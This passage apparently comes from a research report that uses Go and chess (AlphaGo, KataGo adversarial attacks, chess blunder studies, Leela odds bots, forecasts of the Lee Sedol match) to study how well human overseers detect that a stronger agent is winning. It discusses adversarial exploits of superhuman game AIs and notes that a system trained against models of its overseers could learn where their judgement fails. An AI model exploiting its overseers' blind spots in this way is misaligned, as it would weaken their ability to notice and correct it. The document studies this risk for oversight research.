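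The detection lag was eight moves, or four turns for each player. We can date it more precisely than anything in game 5 because Hassabis was reading a recorded number instead of judging someone's mood from their face. He first wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of its value network, the part of the program that estimates who is winning.

Lee was much weaker than AlphaGo over the match, but he had the better position for those eight moves. AlphaGo's estimate was wrong throughout them, so anyone relying on it would have been misled. The estimate was about 70 percent at move 79 of game 4, when it was wrong, and slightly above 70 percent at move 68 of game 5, when it was right as far as anyone can tell. Fan and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two cases from the figure alone, and could do so only by going through the program's data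 afterwards.

AlphaGo also detected the problem too late to recover. It is unknown whether a stronger player could have rescued its position at move 87. Its eight-move lag was shorter than Lee's lag of 13 to 22 moves, but how much a lag matters depends on how quickly the position gets worse.

### A level game that looked nearly won

A year later, in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie three times, the first by half a point. Both sides' judgements are on record only for the second game, played on 25 May 2017.

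Ke deliberately made the game complicated, and for a long time it worked. DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo's analysis rated his first 50 moves as virtually perfect, and Hassabis called the first 100 the best that anyone had played against this version of the program. Ke said afterwards that in the middle of the game he had thought he was very close to winning and could feel his heart thumping. According to Silver, AlphaGo had rated the position as balanced, perhaps slightly better for Ke after the opening, and its estimate pointed to a win only towards the end. Ke resigned (American Go E-Journal, 2017).

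By AlphaGo's estimate, Ke had about an even chance at that stage, so he was too optimistic about a level position rather than missing a loss in progress. An estimate that starts too high has further to fall before it crosses any threshold, so an overseer with this bias will notice a loss late even if the estimate then moves at the right speed. Neither Ke nor DeepMind gave the move at which his view changed, so the lag can't be calculated.

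He was unusually clear-sighted after the game, saying that he had thought he was near to winning, "but that might not have been what AlphaGo was thinking". Professionals have since learned from ten years of engine analysis to distrust their own optimism, though a match in 2026 suggests that they can distrust it too much.

### A probable false alarm in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, then ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. As the weaker player, Shin received two extra stones at the start, which is Go's version of an odds game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the stones put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with a win rate of 99 percent. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the other two.

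In the second game Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked, but he came under pressure in the middle of the game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he said afterwards he had at one point thought he was going to lose. He calmed himself, found the right move and won by 4.5 points.

Shin's win rate had wavered at the time. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a news brief that a language model generated, gives its low point as 89 percent. That source deserves little trust, but if the figure is roughly right, he was worried about losing a position that an engine rated heavily in his favour.

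His alarm was false as a judgement of the position, but he may have been right to worry about the match. The starting win rate of 99 percent assumes two equally strong players. Shin had just lost badly after starting a game at about that figure, and according to 观察者网, KataGo had an overwhelming record in earlier two-stone games against professionals. For these two players, a drop from 99 to 89 percent could have turned Shin from a modest favourite into an underdog.

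羊城晚报 gives another reason why professionals now get nervous. When an AI opponent starts a fight or leaves one of its own endangered groups alone, the human player almost takes for granted that it has worked out a reply, which affects the player's mood and strategy. Lee was delighted when he saw AlphaGo's group die, but a professional today would be more likely to suspect a reason. That suspicion would have helped Lee in game 5, though it would have been wrong in game 4, when AlphaGo really had made a mistake.

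An overseer who reasons this way is using the opponent's reputation as evidence about the board. This helps the overseer notice a losing position sooner, but it also causes false alarms. Like expecting to lose to a higher-rated opponent, it can produce correct warnings even when the overseer doesn't understand the position.

### Superhuman programs that do not notice

In game 4 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo was in trouble for eight moves before its estimated chance of winning reflected it. In a typical loss to an attacking program that amateurs can beat, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for most of the game.

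Wang and colleagues also tracked the error in KataGo's predictions during these games. In the games KataGo lost, the error stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end, then dropped close to its normal level. In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a single local fight. The attacking program's estimates for itself changed much more slowly. They strongly disagreed with KataGo's estimates of the same position, which were more confident but wrong.

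KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually fell only after it was too late to save the game. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the program as confident of victory "even many moves after it has irreversibly lost", so the lead time, as this report uses the term, is negative by many moves. The website adds that KataGo had missed many earlier chances to save its stones. A warning at that stage would therefore have been useful, and a human player of modest strength could have given it, since people who know the pattern can easily explain to novices how to defend against it.

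Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three approaches by training new attackers against each. The first was the extra training that KataGo's developers had already given it. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and the defender trained against them. For the third, they built a program around a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to see whether KataGo's older type of network was at fault.

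| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on dangerous positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same, against a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
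| The same, against the same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level, so none of these KataGo versions was playing weakly. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as many positions, but the attackers in the third and fourth rows still won about half their games against a far deeper search.

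The defender in the nine-round experiment usually learned to beat each new attacker quickly, but what it learned did not carry over to the next one. To a human, most of the successful attacks look like variations on one idea and about equally hard to defend against.

KataGo's developer offers an explanation in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments. The program learns by playing itself, and positions of this kind come up too rarely in its own games for it to learn them well. There are enormous numbers of variations, and each attacker finds and exploits one or two weak spots. The developer also looked at a separate weakness the researchers had found, involving a rule against repeating positions. KataGo's predictions for those positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule applied, even though the rule decided the game. An overseer could check any evaluator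 the same way, by changing something that should affect its estimate and seeing whether the estimate changes.

Tseng and colleagues measured who won but did not report the defended programs' estimated chances of winning during the games. Their results therefore don't show whether the extra training made KataGo detect earlier that it was losing, though in the games it still lost, any detection came too late to help.

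According to its training log, KataGo has since gained stronger networks in 2025 and 2026 and official support for transformers in July 2026, and it began switching to transformers for self-play in late August. The developers describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but the log gives no results against attacking programs. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was much weaker than KataGo's, so its losses don't show that the new models share the weakness. But it lost a few games even to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo's older type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning through self-play causes the weakness in both types of network, and KataGo's new models still learn that way.

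## How well do chess players judge their own positions?

The Go evidence comes from a handful of games, and much of it depends on what observers read in a player's face. Chess has records of hundreds of millions of games, many with the time spent on each move. Hardly any include the player's own estimate of who was winning, but we can infer something about players' judgement from their choices, since a player who voluntarily enters a lost position has usually failed to see that it is lost.

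Psychologists disagree about how chess players judge positions. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that experts rely on recognising familiar patterns of pieces. Dennis Holding later offered a rival theory called SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge, which puts more weight on looking ahead. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a reply to Holding, argues that SEEK lacks key mechanisms that pattern recognition could provide. If judgement comes mostly from search, extra thinking time should correct many of an overseer's mistakes, but if it comes mostly from patterns, more time may not help the overseer understand an unfamiliar position.

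### Mistakes in solved endgames

The cleanest measurements come from positions that computers have solved. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) took every position with at most six pieces from two collections of games, which gave them 24.6 million positions from amateur games on a free internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

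A blunder that turns a draw into a loss is a turning point under perfect play. The researchers excluded positions that were already lost, since no move could make them worse. Their data therefore cover how players get into lost positions, but not how long they take to realise they are losing.

To measure danger, they divided the number of blunders available by the number of legal moves. They call this ratio the blunder potential. If 8 of 20 legal moves throw away the result, it is 0.4, and a player moving at random would blunder 40 percent of the time. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly fits their record. Writing β for the blunder potential, and supposing that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

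chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Random mover | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Skill reduces blunders, but the position matters more. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, the strongest players blundered more often than the weakest when the blunder potential of their positions was 0.2 higher. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the published examples of these positions, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so a clever gamble doesn't explain the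 mistakes.

An Elo gap is therefore a poor guide to whether an overseer will go wrong at a particular moment. Blunder potential is a better guide, but the overseer can't calculate it without already knowing which moves are blunders, which would make the warning unnecessary.

Some blunders are also harder to see than others. Anderson and colleagues reason that if the opponent has only one good reply and many bad ones, the player may not realise the move can be punished. Counting the opponent's good and bad replies helped them predict blunders, particularly among positions with the same blunder potential.

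In three-minute games, the blunder rate hardly changed once a player had more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even compared with others facing the same position. They probably took longer because they didn't know what to do. These results fit the pattern account slightly better than the search account, though players can't search much in a three-minute game anyway.

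### Larger errors by the side that is behind

Outside solved endgames, researchers have to rely on engines to measure error, usually as the engine's score for the best move minus its score for the move played. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used more than 150,000 games to study how this error changes with the state of the game. Errors grew steadily from the smallest advantage upward, though the researchers had expected players to become careless only once they were more than a pawn ahead. Errors were also significantly larger for a player who was behind than for one who was ahead by the same amount.

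*When Data Serves Turkey* (Regan, 2016) repeated the analysis with newer engines and 2.9 million positions from games between players with nearly the same rating. Players rated around 2600 lost an average of 0.06 pawns per move in level positions and 0.12 when they were 0.75 pawns ahead.

Near equality, the doubling in error is far too large to come from players reasonably ignoring differences that no longer affect the result. On the Lichess curve, a small slip at +0.75 lowers win probability by about 2 percent less than the same slip at 0. On the steeper grandmaster curve in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the reduction is about 8 percent smaller. Regan reports that he and Tamal Biswas also found evidence against this rational explanation.

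Regan and Haworth found that they could level out the errors by measuring every score on a logarithmic scale, where an advantage or disadvantage of x pawns becomes ln(1 + x). They speculate that people perceive differences in value relative to the size of the lead or deficit. The consequences for a player who is getting into trouble are easy to calculate for a slip of half a pawn:

| Score before the slip | Size of the slip on the logarithmic scale | Win probability lost on the Lichess curve |
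|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.29 | 4.5 points |
| 0 | 0.41 | 4.6 points |
| −1 | 0.22 | 4.4 points |
| −3 | 0.12 | 3.3 points |

When a player is three pawns down, the slip lowers win probability by about 70 percent as much as it would from a level position, but on the logarithmic scale it is less than a third of the size. If perception follows that scale, players become less sensitive to further decline as their position worsens, and their sensitivity falls faster than the stakes do. That would make it harder for them to notice crossing the 0.25 threshold, which lies at a deficit of about three pawns.

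The larger errors could have other explanations. A player who is behind may deliberately take risks that an engine can refute but a human opponent might not. The player may also be having a bad day, which would explain both the deficit and the next mistake. One commenter on Regan's post suggests that lopsided positions are more tactical, and that engines outdo people most in tactics. Regan accepts that this could be part of the explanation.

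If the risk-taking explanation is right, it is hard to infer from players' moves whether they know they are in danger. A large error may come from a player who hasn't noticed the danger or from one who has noticed and is taking a risk to save the game, and the engine records the same drop in evaluation for both.

### Where the engine's zero is not level for people

Engine scores are an imperfect standard even when the engine plays far better than any human. Anderson and colleagues avoided them because an engine can score one move above another when both lead to the same result. Regan reports in his replies to comments that two engines rank the same move first in only 70-odd percent of positions from human games. From his own data, he estimated the rating of perfect play at about 3200 using unadjusted errors and nearly 3400 using rescaled ones, and both versions fitted the data extremely well.

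A more basic problem is that two equally good players may not have equal chances in a position that an engine scores as level. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 puts within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Players on Lichess reached them about 16 million times in October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's average score with the score that the players' ratings predicted and called the difference the skew.

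Small differences of this kind could easily be chance, so Park divided the players into two groups with no accounts in common and measured each position's skew in each group. He compared positions only with others from the same opening, because some openings may suit White. A skew of 1 point in one group predicted a skew of 0.69 points in the other. Correcting for measurement noise raises that figure to about 1, so the skew carries over almost completely. It appeared again in June 2026, even in games between players who were not in the October sample.

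The skew is usually small, with a median of about two percentage points, which hardly affects a threshold of 0.25. But 71 positions had a skew of at least five percentage points, equivalent to a rating gap of about 50 points, in the same direction in both groups. In the six positions Park illustrates, the skew ranges from 8 to 18 percentage points. If one side's true chance is 0.32 and the engine's curve gives 0.50, an overseer who correctly says 0.32 will look too pessimistic and may be counted as raising a false alarm.

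Players seemed to respond to these differences during play. In the 71 positions, the side with the worse results took an average of 4.2 seconds over its next move, and the other side took 2.5. The average was 3.2 in comparable positions without much skew. The side with the worse results also thought for unusually long 12.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for the other side.

Long thinks would be a weak warning signal. If someone treated every long think in these positions as a sign of trouble, and the two sides moved equally often, about 69 percent of the warnings would be right. But 88 percent of the disfavoured side's moves would bring no warning.

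It is also unclear whether the extra seconds reflect a sense of losing. The favoured side moved faster than normal, as would happen if one player were following prepared moves and the other had run out of them. Unfamiliarity would then slow the second player down even if they had no sense of losing. Park also notes the opposite case, in which "a player can be lost without noticing, and spend nothing".

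The study doesn't establish that the positions themselves cause the skew, since players who choose a particular line may know it unusually well. Park plans a randomised experiment to separate these two explanations. All the positions come from the opening, and about three quarters of the data are from blitz games, so the size of the skew in lopsided middlegames from slower games is unknown.

### How hard is the best line to follow?

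An engine's score assumes that both sides go on to play the best moves. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how realistic that is. His model starts from the gap between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. The larger the gap, the easier the best move is to find:

chance of finding the best move = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / Δ₀))

Δ₀ is the player's resolution, which Barthelemy sets at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. The chance of finding the whole line is the product of the chances over the next eight half-moves. The line's entropy, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that product. A line of forced moves has an entropy near 0. The maximum for eight half-moves is 8 bits, and Barthelemy treats anything above 4 as hard for a person to handle.

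Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the next at every step. In this model, an expert finds all eight half-moves about 95 percent of the time, with an entropy of less than 0.1 bits. An intermediate player does so about 8 percent of the time, with an entropy of 3.6 bits, and a beginner about 2 percent of the time, with an entropy of 5.5 bits. All three see the same engine score, but it reflects what will probably happen only for the expert.

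Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners and intermediate players, lines above 4 bits were common whether the position was level or one side was several pawns ahead. For experts, they were concentrated in positions within a pawn of equality, which made up about 64 percent of the total. Players usually start to lose from such positions, so even experts may find the start of a loss harder to follow than its later stages.

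When two moves are equally good, the gap between them is zero, so the model rates the choice as maximally difficult even though either move would do. This may account for some of the difficulty it assigns to level positions, which Barthelemy suggests score high because they offer more workable moves. The scores also come from a formula, with no test of whether people failed to find the moves.

According to Park, Barthelemy has developed related measures. One tracks how fragile a position is and peaks around move 15. Another estimates the mental burden of playing each starting position in Chess960, a variant with shuffled back-rank pieces, and correlates only weakly with the engine's evaluation. Barthelemy checked the burden measure against human thinking times but not against game results.

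### Losing with an extra rook

Odds games make it unusually easy to see a player's position get worse, because the human starts with a large lead. Since 2024 the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero have run versions of the engine that begin without a knight, a rook or a queen.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the strictest test so far. On 29 November 2025, strong Israeli club players played on real boards with 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela started 31 games without one of its rooks, and it moved at blitz speed while playing up to 12 games at once. It won 18 of the 31, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average rating was 2166, though many were young players whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

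Much stronger players have done little better at faster speeds. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster who regularly wins a major online blitz tournament, played 16 games against Leela at knight odds in May 2025. He won the first and lost 13 of the other 15 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games without a win. Nakamura played again a few weeks later with an extra rook. According to Kaufman (2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*), he expected the bigger handicap to help more and was surprised to lose by 9.5 to 4.5.

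In 2026 the organisers of the Leela Odds Challenges offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of the chess engine Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela starting without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, rated above 2700 at blitz, won the prize.

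| Human side | Handicap | Time per player | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 9 out of 31 (29%) |
| Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2 out of 16 (12.5%) |
| Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 4.5 out of 14 (32%) |
| Felix Xie, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 25 out of 57 (44%) |
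| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 20 out of 34 (59%) |

A player can lose a won position through a series of errors that are each too small to notice. The organisers put the value of the missing rook at roughly four pawns. Regan's grandmasters lost 0.12 pawns per move when they were slightly ahead. At that rate, a player facing an opponent who makes no errors would lose a four-pawn lead in about 33 moves and be three pawns behind 25 moves later. On the Lichess curve, losing the four-pawn lead lowers the win probability from about 81 to 50 percent, or roughly one percentage point per move.

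Real games are less smooth than this. In Jerusalem, Leela typically wore down the human's lead until one serious human error made the game close, and then won as the human made further small errors. The mistakes were rarely obvious, and came in complicated positions that players of this strength can usually work out given enough time. In the 2026 challenge, Leela often kept the position closed so that the human could make progress only by giving back material. Players also often failed to win endgames in which they were still about a piece ahead. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

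The organisers also looked at accuracy, a score out of 100 that Lichess calculates from how much each move lowers the player's win percentage. No human won a Jerusalem rook-odds game with accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The organisers conclude that winning requires near-perfect play, but the winners' high scores partly reflect how accuracy is calculated. A slip lowers win percentage only a little when one side is far ahead, so a player who keeps the lead scores well even after a few slips. The losers' scores are more informative because they show that a player who starts a rook up can lose while making moves that mostly look fine.

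### An amateur against full-strength Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, whose estimated rating was about 1100, tried a similar experiment against ordinary Stockfish 14. With an extra queen, titotal avoided complications, exchanged pieces at every chance, and lost only one game in ten. With two extra bishops, the results were about even. With an extra rook, titotal lost around 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one.

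The difference between two bishops and a rook is surprising, since the usual piece values put them only a point apart. Titotal attributes it to the rook sitting in the corner until late in the game, which makes the opening in effect equal. By the time the rook became useful, Stockfish had usually erased most of the lead. Someone counting pieces at move 10 would count an extra rook that wasn't yet useful.

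Titotal misjudged a position against Stockfish. Titotal had a rook against a knight, plus an extra pawn, and thought the game looked completely won. But the rook was under threat, and only one rook move would have kept the advantage. Titotal correctly saw that moving the rook one square up or down would allow a knight fork, an attack on the king and rook at once, and moved it to c4 instead. Stockfish then gave check with the knight, drove the king to f1, and forked the king and rook with the bishop.

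Titotal had looked for danger and found some, which made the chosen square feel safe. Titotal correctly judged who was ahead in this position but missed how few moves preserved the lead, which is close to what Anderson and colleagues mean by blunder potential.

### A bot tuned to human mistakes

Stockfish beat titotal without any special preparation for handicap games, whereas the Leela odds bots are trained for them. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that the bots' networks trained against Maia, a family of neural networks that imitate human players. The bots therefore learned which positions people tend to misplay, even when perfect play would refute the bots' moves.

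The same commenter says that, until recently, the bot played worse when it searched more than about 1,000 positions, because the search found the correct replies to its best traps and rejected those traps. The developers have since added "contempt", a setting that makes the search treat the opponent as fallible.

People disagree about how much of the bots' success comes from trickery. On the forum where Kaufman reported Nakamura's rook-odds match, one member argued that the bot plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, which would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman, who helps run the bots, partly disagreed. He said that the side that is behind is right to avoid exchanges against any opponent, because trailing by 9 units to 8 is better than trailing by 5 to 4. He added that the bots do far better than normal engines in odds games against programs that imitate people,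 but conceded that their edge is probably smaller against traditional engines.

The worry for overseers is that a system trained against models of them could learn where their judgement fails, even if nobody intends it to deceive. But humans can adapt too. Xiong had a losing record on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, and credited his eventual win partly to earlier practice against the full queen-odds bot.

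*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing against the bot to "playing chess while tired" and describes blundering again and again. The bot doesn't seem invincible, and beating it doesn't feel especially difficult. Another player in the discussion had to learn not to relax when the bot was down to its last few pieces, because it had forced a stalemate, which is a draw, a couple of times. These players evidently noticed their mistakes, but it is unclear from their descriptions whether they did so before or after the bot replied.

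### What a running estimate would add

The odds games show positions getting worse, but not whether the players noticed. Two players in Jerusalem could lose with identical moves. One might see the lead shrinking from move 20 but find no way to stop it, while the other might feel comfortable until the final combination on move 45. Their results and accuracy scores would be the same, even though the first player needed a stronger helper and the second needed a warning.

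Asking each player for a win probability before every move would show whether estimates decline with small errors or drop only after a serious one. If they usually drop only after a serious error, players are missing the gradual decline, and a running total of small losses would help them. Players have time to write down an estimate in games with 90 minutes each, but in three-minute blitz, answering would take enough time to make them lose some games.

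Each player would have to give two estimates of their expected score, one for a game between equals and one for the game against Leela, because in odds games the two are far apart from the start. The Jerusalem players began with a lead that would be expected to score about 81 percent between equals, but they scored 29 percent against Leela.

Draws offer a crude substitute for a stated estimate. Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone well for the human. A player who cares only about points should accept if they expect to average less than half a point by playing on. Accepting a draw with an extra rook therefore suggests that the player doesn't think the rook is enough, and the average Jerusalem player would have been right. Leela Chess Zero reports that weaker players generally accept these draws while stronger ones play on. That pattern is hard to see in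 Jerusalem, where the titled players drew 5 of their 17 rook-odds games and the rest drew 3 of 14. Prize money for a draw may also have tempted players who thought they were winning.

Resigning also shows how a player judges their position, but players resign late and for mixed reasons. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says they resign more readily than usual against the bot because the games don't affect anyone's rating and the bot always accepts a rematch.

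### Kasparov's resignation in 1997

The best-known resignation against a computer may have been a mistake. In the second game of his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, playing Black, had been under pressure for a long time and resigned after White's 45th move. Analysts soon pointed to a queen move that appeared to lead to a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. If that defence works, Kasparov resigned a game he could have drawn.

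Even then, this would be an unusual false alarm, because Kasparov was right that his position had become much worse, and a warning some moves earlier would have been justified. His mistake would have been to treat a bad position as a certain loss. A modern engine could help determine whether the defence holds, but it could not show how likely Kasparov was to find it and carry it out against Deep Blue, which is what he needed to know when deciding whether to play on.

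By most accounts, Kasparov assumed that the machine would not have allowed such a simple escape. Go professionals now give AI programs the same benefit of the doubt, but Kasparov acted on it by resigning, so he had no later moves in which to discover that he was wrong.

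## How well do experts forecast the result of a game?

In 1997, Kasparov may have given up a draw against Deep Blue because he trusted the machine's judgement too much. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, most Go experts underestimated it.

A forecast made before a game can use only the players' records and guesses about how the players have changed since, while one made during play can also use the position. An overseer can be good at one kind of forecast and bad at the other, and only a forecast made during play can show that the advantage has shifted.

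### Forecasts before the AlphaGo match

Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. According to Associated Press' *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, he said in February 2016 that AlphaGo had played slightly below his level when it beat Fan Hui the previous October, and that it had not had enough time to improve. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a poll on the Go forum Life in 19x19, 80 of 113 voters (71 percent) picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo, and 10 thought the match too close to call. Only 12 chose the actual score, 4–1 to AlphaGo.

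The strongest players were the most confident. In Korean press reports translated by a Life in 19x19 member, Ke Jie, Park Junghwan and Iyama Yuta all expected Lee to win 5–0. Laskos, in *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, quotes the professional Myungwan Kim as saying that colleagues who had studied the October games generally thought AlphaGo would need a head start of one or two stones against Lee. University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that the professional community gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game. If the games were independent, that would put its chance of winning the match below 1 percent.

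People who probably knew much less about Go came closer. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site, attracted 571 forecasters. According to a comment posted on the site before the match, the crowd gave AlphaGo a 55 percent chance of winning. Their final forecast of 98 percent is unimpressive because the question closed after AlphaGo had won the first two games.

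Some insiders were cautious too. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Hajin Lee, then secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance after hearing more about how AlphaGo worked. In the same article, Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on the human.

### Evidence that was five months old

The professionals had probably judged the October version of AlphaGo well. The comment on Good Judgment Open compares AlphaGo's October rating of 3140 with Lee's 3515. Under the Elo formula, AlphaGo would have a 10 percent chance of winning each game. The professionals had reached a similar figure by studying its moves.

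But Lee faced a different program in March. A chart that DeepMind (2017) published later rates the version that beat Fan at about 3100 and the version that beat Lee at about 3700. Against Lee's 3515, a rating of 3700 gives AlphaGo about a 74 percent chance of winning each game and an 89 percent chance of winning the match. These ratings are approximate, and ratings of programs don't transfer perfectly to games against people, but 600 points is much too large an improvement for those problems to explain. Okun, who reported from the 2017 match in Wuzhen, quotes a similar measurement from DeepMind's David Silver, who said the version that played Lee could give the Fan version three stones. That is more than the one or two stones that Kim's colleagues thought it needed, though Silver warned that handicaps between programs may not apply to people.

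The sceptics had reasons to expect little improvement. A forecaster on Good Judgment Open, whom another commenter called a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record), said that chess computers had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov. A member of Life in 19x19 noted that Go programs had improved in jumps separated by long plateaus. Another noted that hundreds of extra processors had raised AlphaGo's rating by only 28 points. These arguments make rapid progress look unlikely, but they don't justify treating it as nearly impossible.

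A forecaster could have separated uncertainty about AlphaGo's strength from uncertainty about the result of each game. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that AlphaGo had improved enough to win 80 percent of its games, and otherwise it would still win 10 percent. Its chance of winning the match would have been about 20 percent, more than twenty times the chance implied by a flat 10 percent per game. The difference arises because any improvement would affect all five games.

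DeepMind's behaviour was also evidence about the result. A commenter on Good Judgment Open asked the superforecaster why the company would schedule the match for March, with a million-dollar prize, if it expected to lose. Waiting a month or two would have given it more time to improve. The superforecaster, who put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 5 to 10 percent, preferred not to infer too much from the team's actions. The prize was weak evidence because Google could easily afford it and had already earned more than that in publicity, as a Life in 19x19 member argued. The date seems to be better evidence. The AlphaGo researcher Chris Maddison told the University of Toronto that private test results had given DeepMind confidence, but that even the team didn't know how the program would do against someone as strong as Lee.

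The day before the match, Lee still expected to win, but no longer by a clean sweep. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, he had heard an explanation of the algorithm and decided that it might have acquired some human intuition. He found out more about the program from this description of how it learned than from its game records, which were months old.

After Lee Sedol lost the first two games, forecasters swung toward AlphaGo. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* shows a crowd of 73 giving Lee a 25 percent chance of winning at least one more. If the games were independent, that is about 9 percent per game, roughly what the professionals had given AlphaGo a week earlier. Lee won game 4. One win at those odds doesn't prove the crowd wrong, but it may have overreacted to the first two games. By April 2017, 46 of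 53 voters in Life in 19x19's *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017) expected AlphaGo to beat both Ke Jie and a team of Chinese professionals.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky has argued that someone can be confident that a stronger player will win without predicting that player's moves. Anyone who could predict every move could play those moves, and so would be just as strong. A chess beginner can't say what Stockfish will do on move 20 but can safely bet that it will win.

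The bet depends on knowing what the player is trying to achieve and that the player is better at it than the opponent. The rules of a board game define the aim, but the Go professionals of 2016 misjudged which player was better. With an AI agent, an overseer can be unsure of either the aim or the agent's relative skill. The overseer might be sure that the agent will achieve its aim and still not know whether that aim is the one the overseer intended.

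When the bet is sound, it gives the overseer a reason to arrange help before play starts or refuse the contest, and to check a strange move before dismissing it as a blunder. But like a forecast from ratings alone, the bet can't give a timely warning, because it would have been the same for game 4, which AlphaGo lost, as for game 5, which it won.

Failing to predict a move can also hurt the stronger player. Maddison said that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that Lee would play move 78, which turned game 4 in his favour.

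People can predict the result of an unfamiliar game with some accuracy. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described 121 mostly new board games, all variants of tic-tac-toe, and had about 20 people predict the result of each before playing it. In the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, people were right 69 percent of the time. A simulation that played random moves was right 57 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 88 percent of the time. An overseer could therefore ask a stronger model whether a contest is lopsided before agreeing to it. But GPT-5's predictions were closer to the results of perfect play than those of its predecessor, o3, and further from people's predictions, and most people may still lose a game that is even under perfect play.

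### Calibration and the Brier score

Once play begins, a forecaster can give a new estimate after every move, and there are two common ways to check whether the estimates are any good. The first is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. The second is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0:

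Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. AlphaGo won the match, so a forecast that gave it a 5 percent chance of winning scores 0.90, and one that gave it 55 percent scores 0.20. A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so scores should be averaged over many events.

An overseer can be calibrated without watching the game, for example by giving a player rated 400 points lower than the opponent a 9 percent chance at every move. An overseer who can tell good positions from bad ones gets a better Brier score, but the improvement is tiny when the players are badly mismatched. The invented cases below compare two calibrated overseers, only one of whom can judge a position.

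| Players | True chances in the positions | Overseer who ignores the board | Overseer who reads the board |
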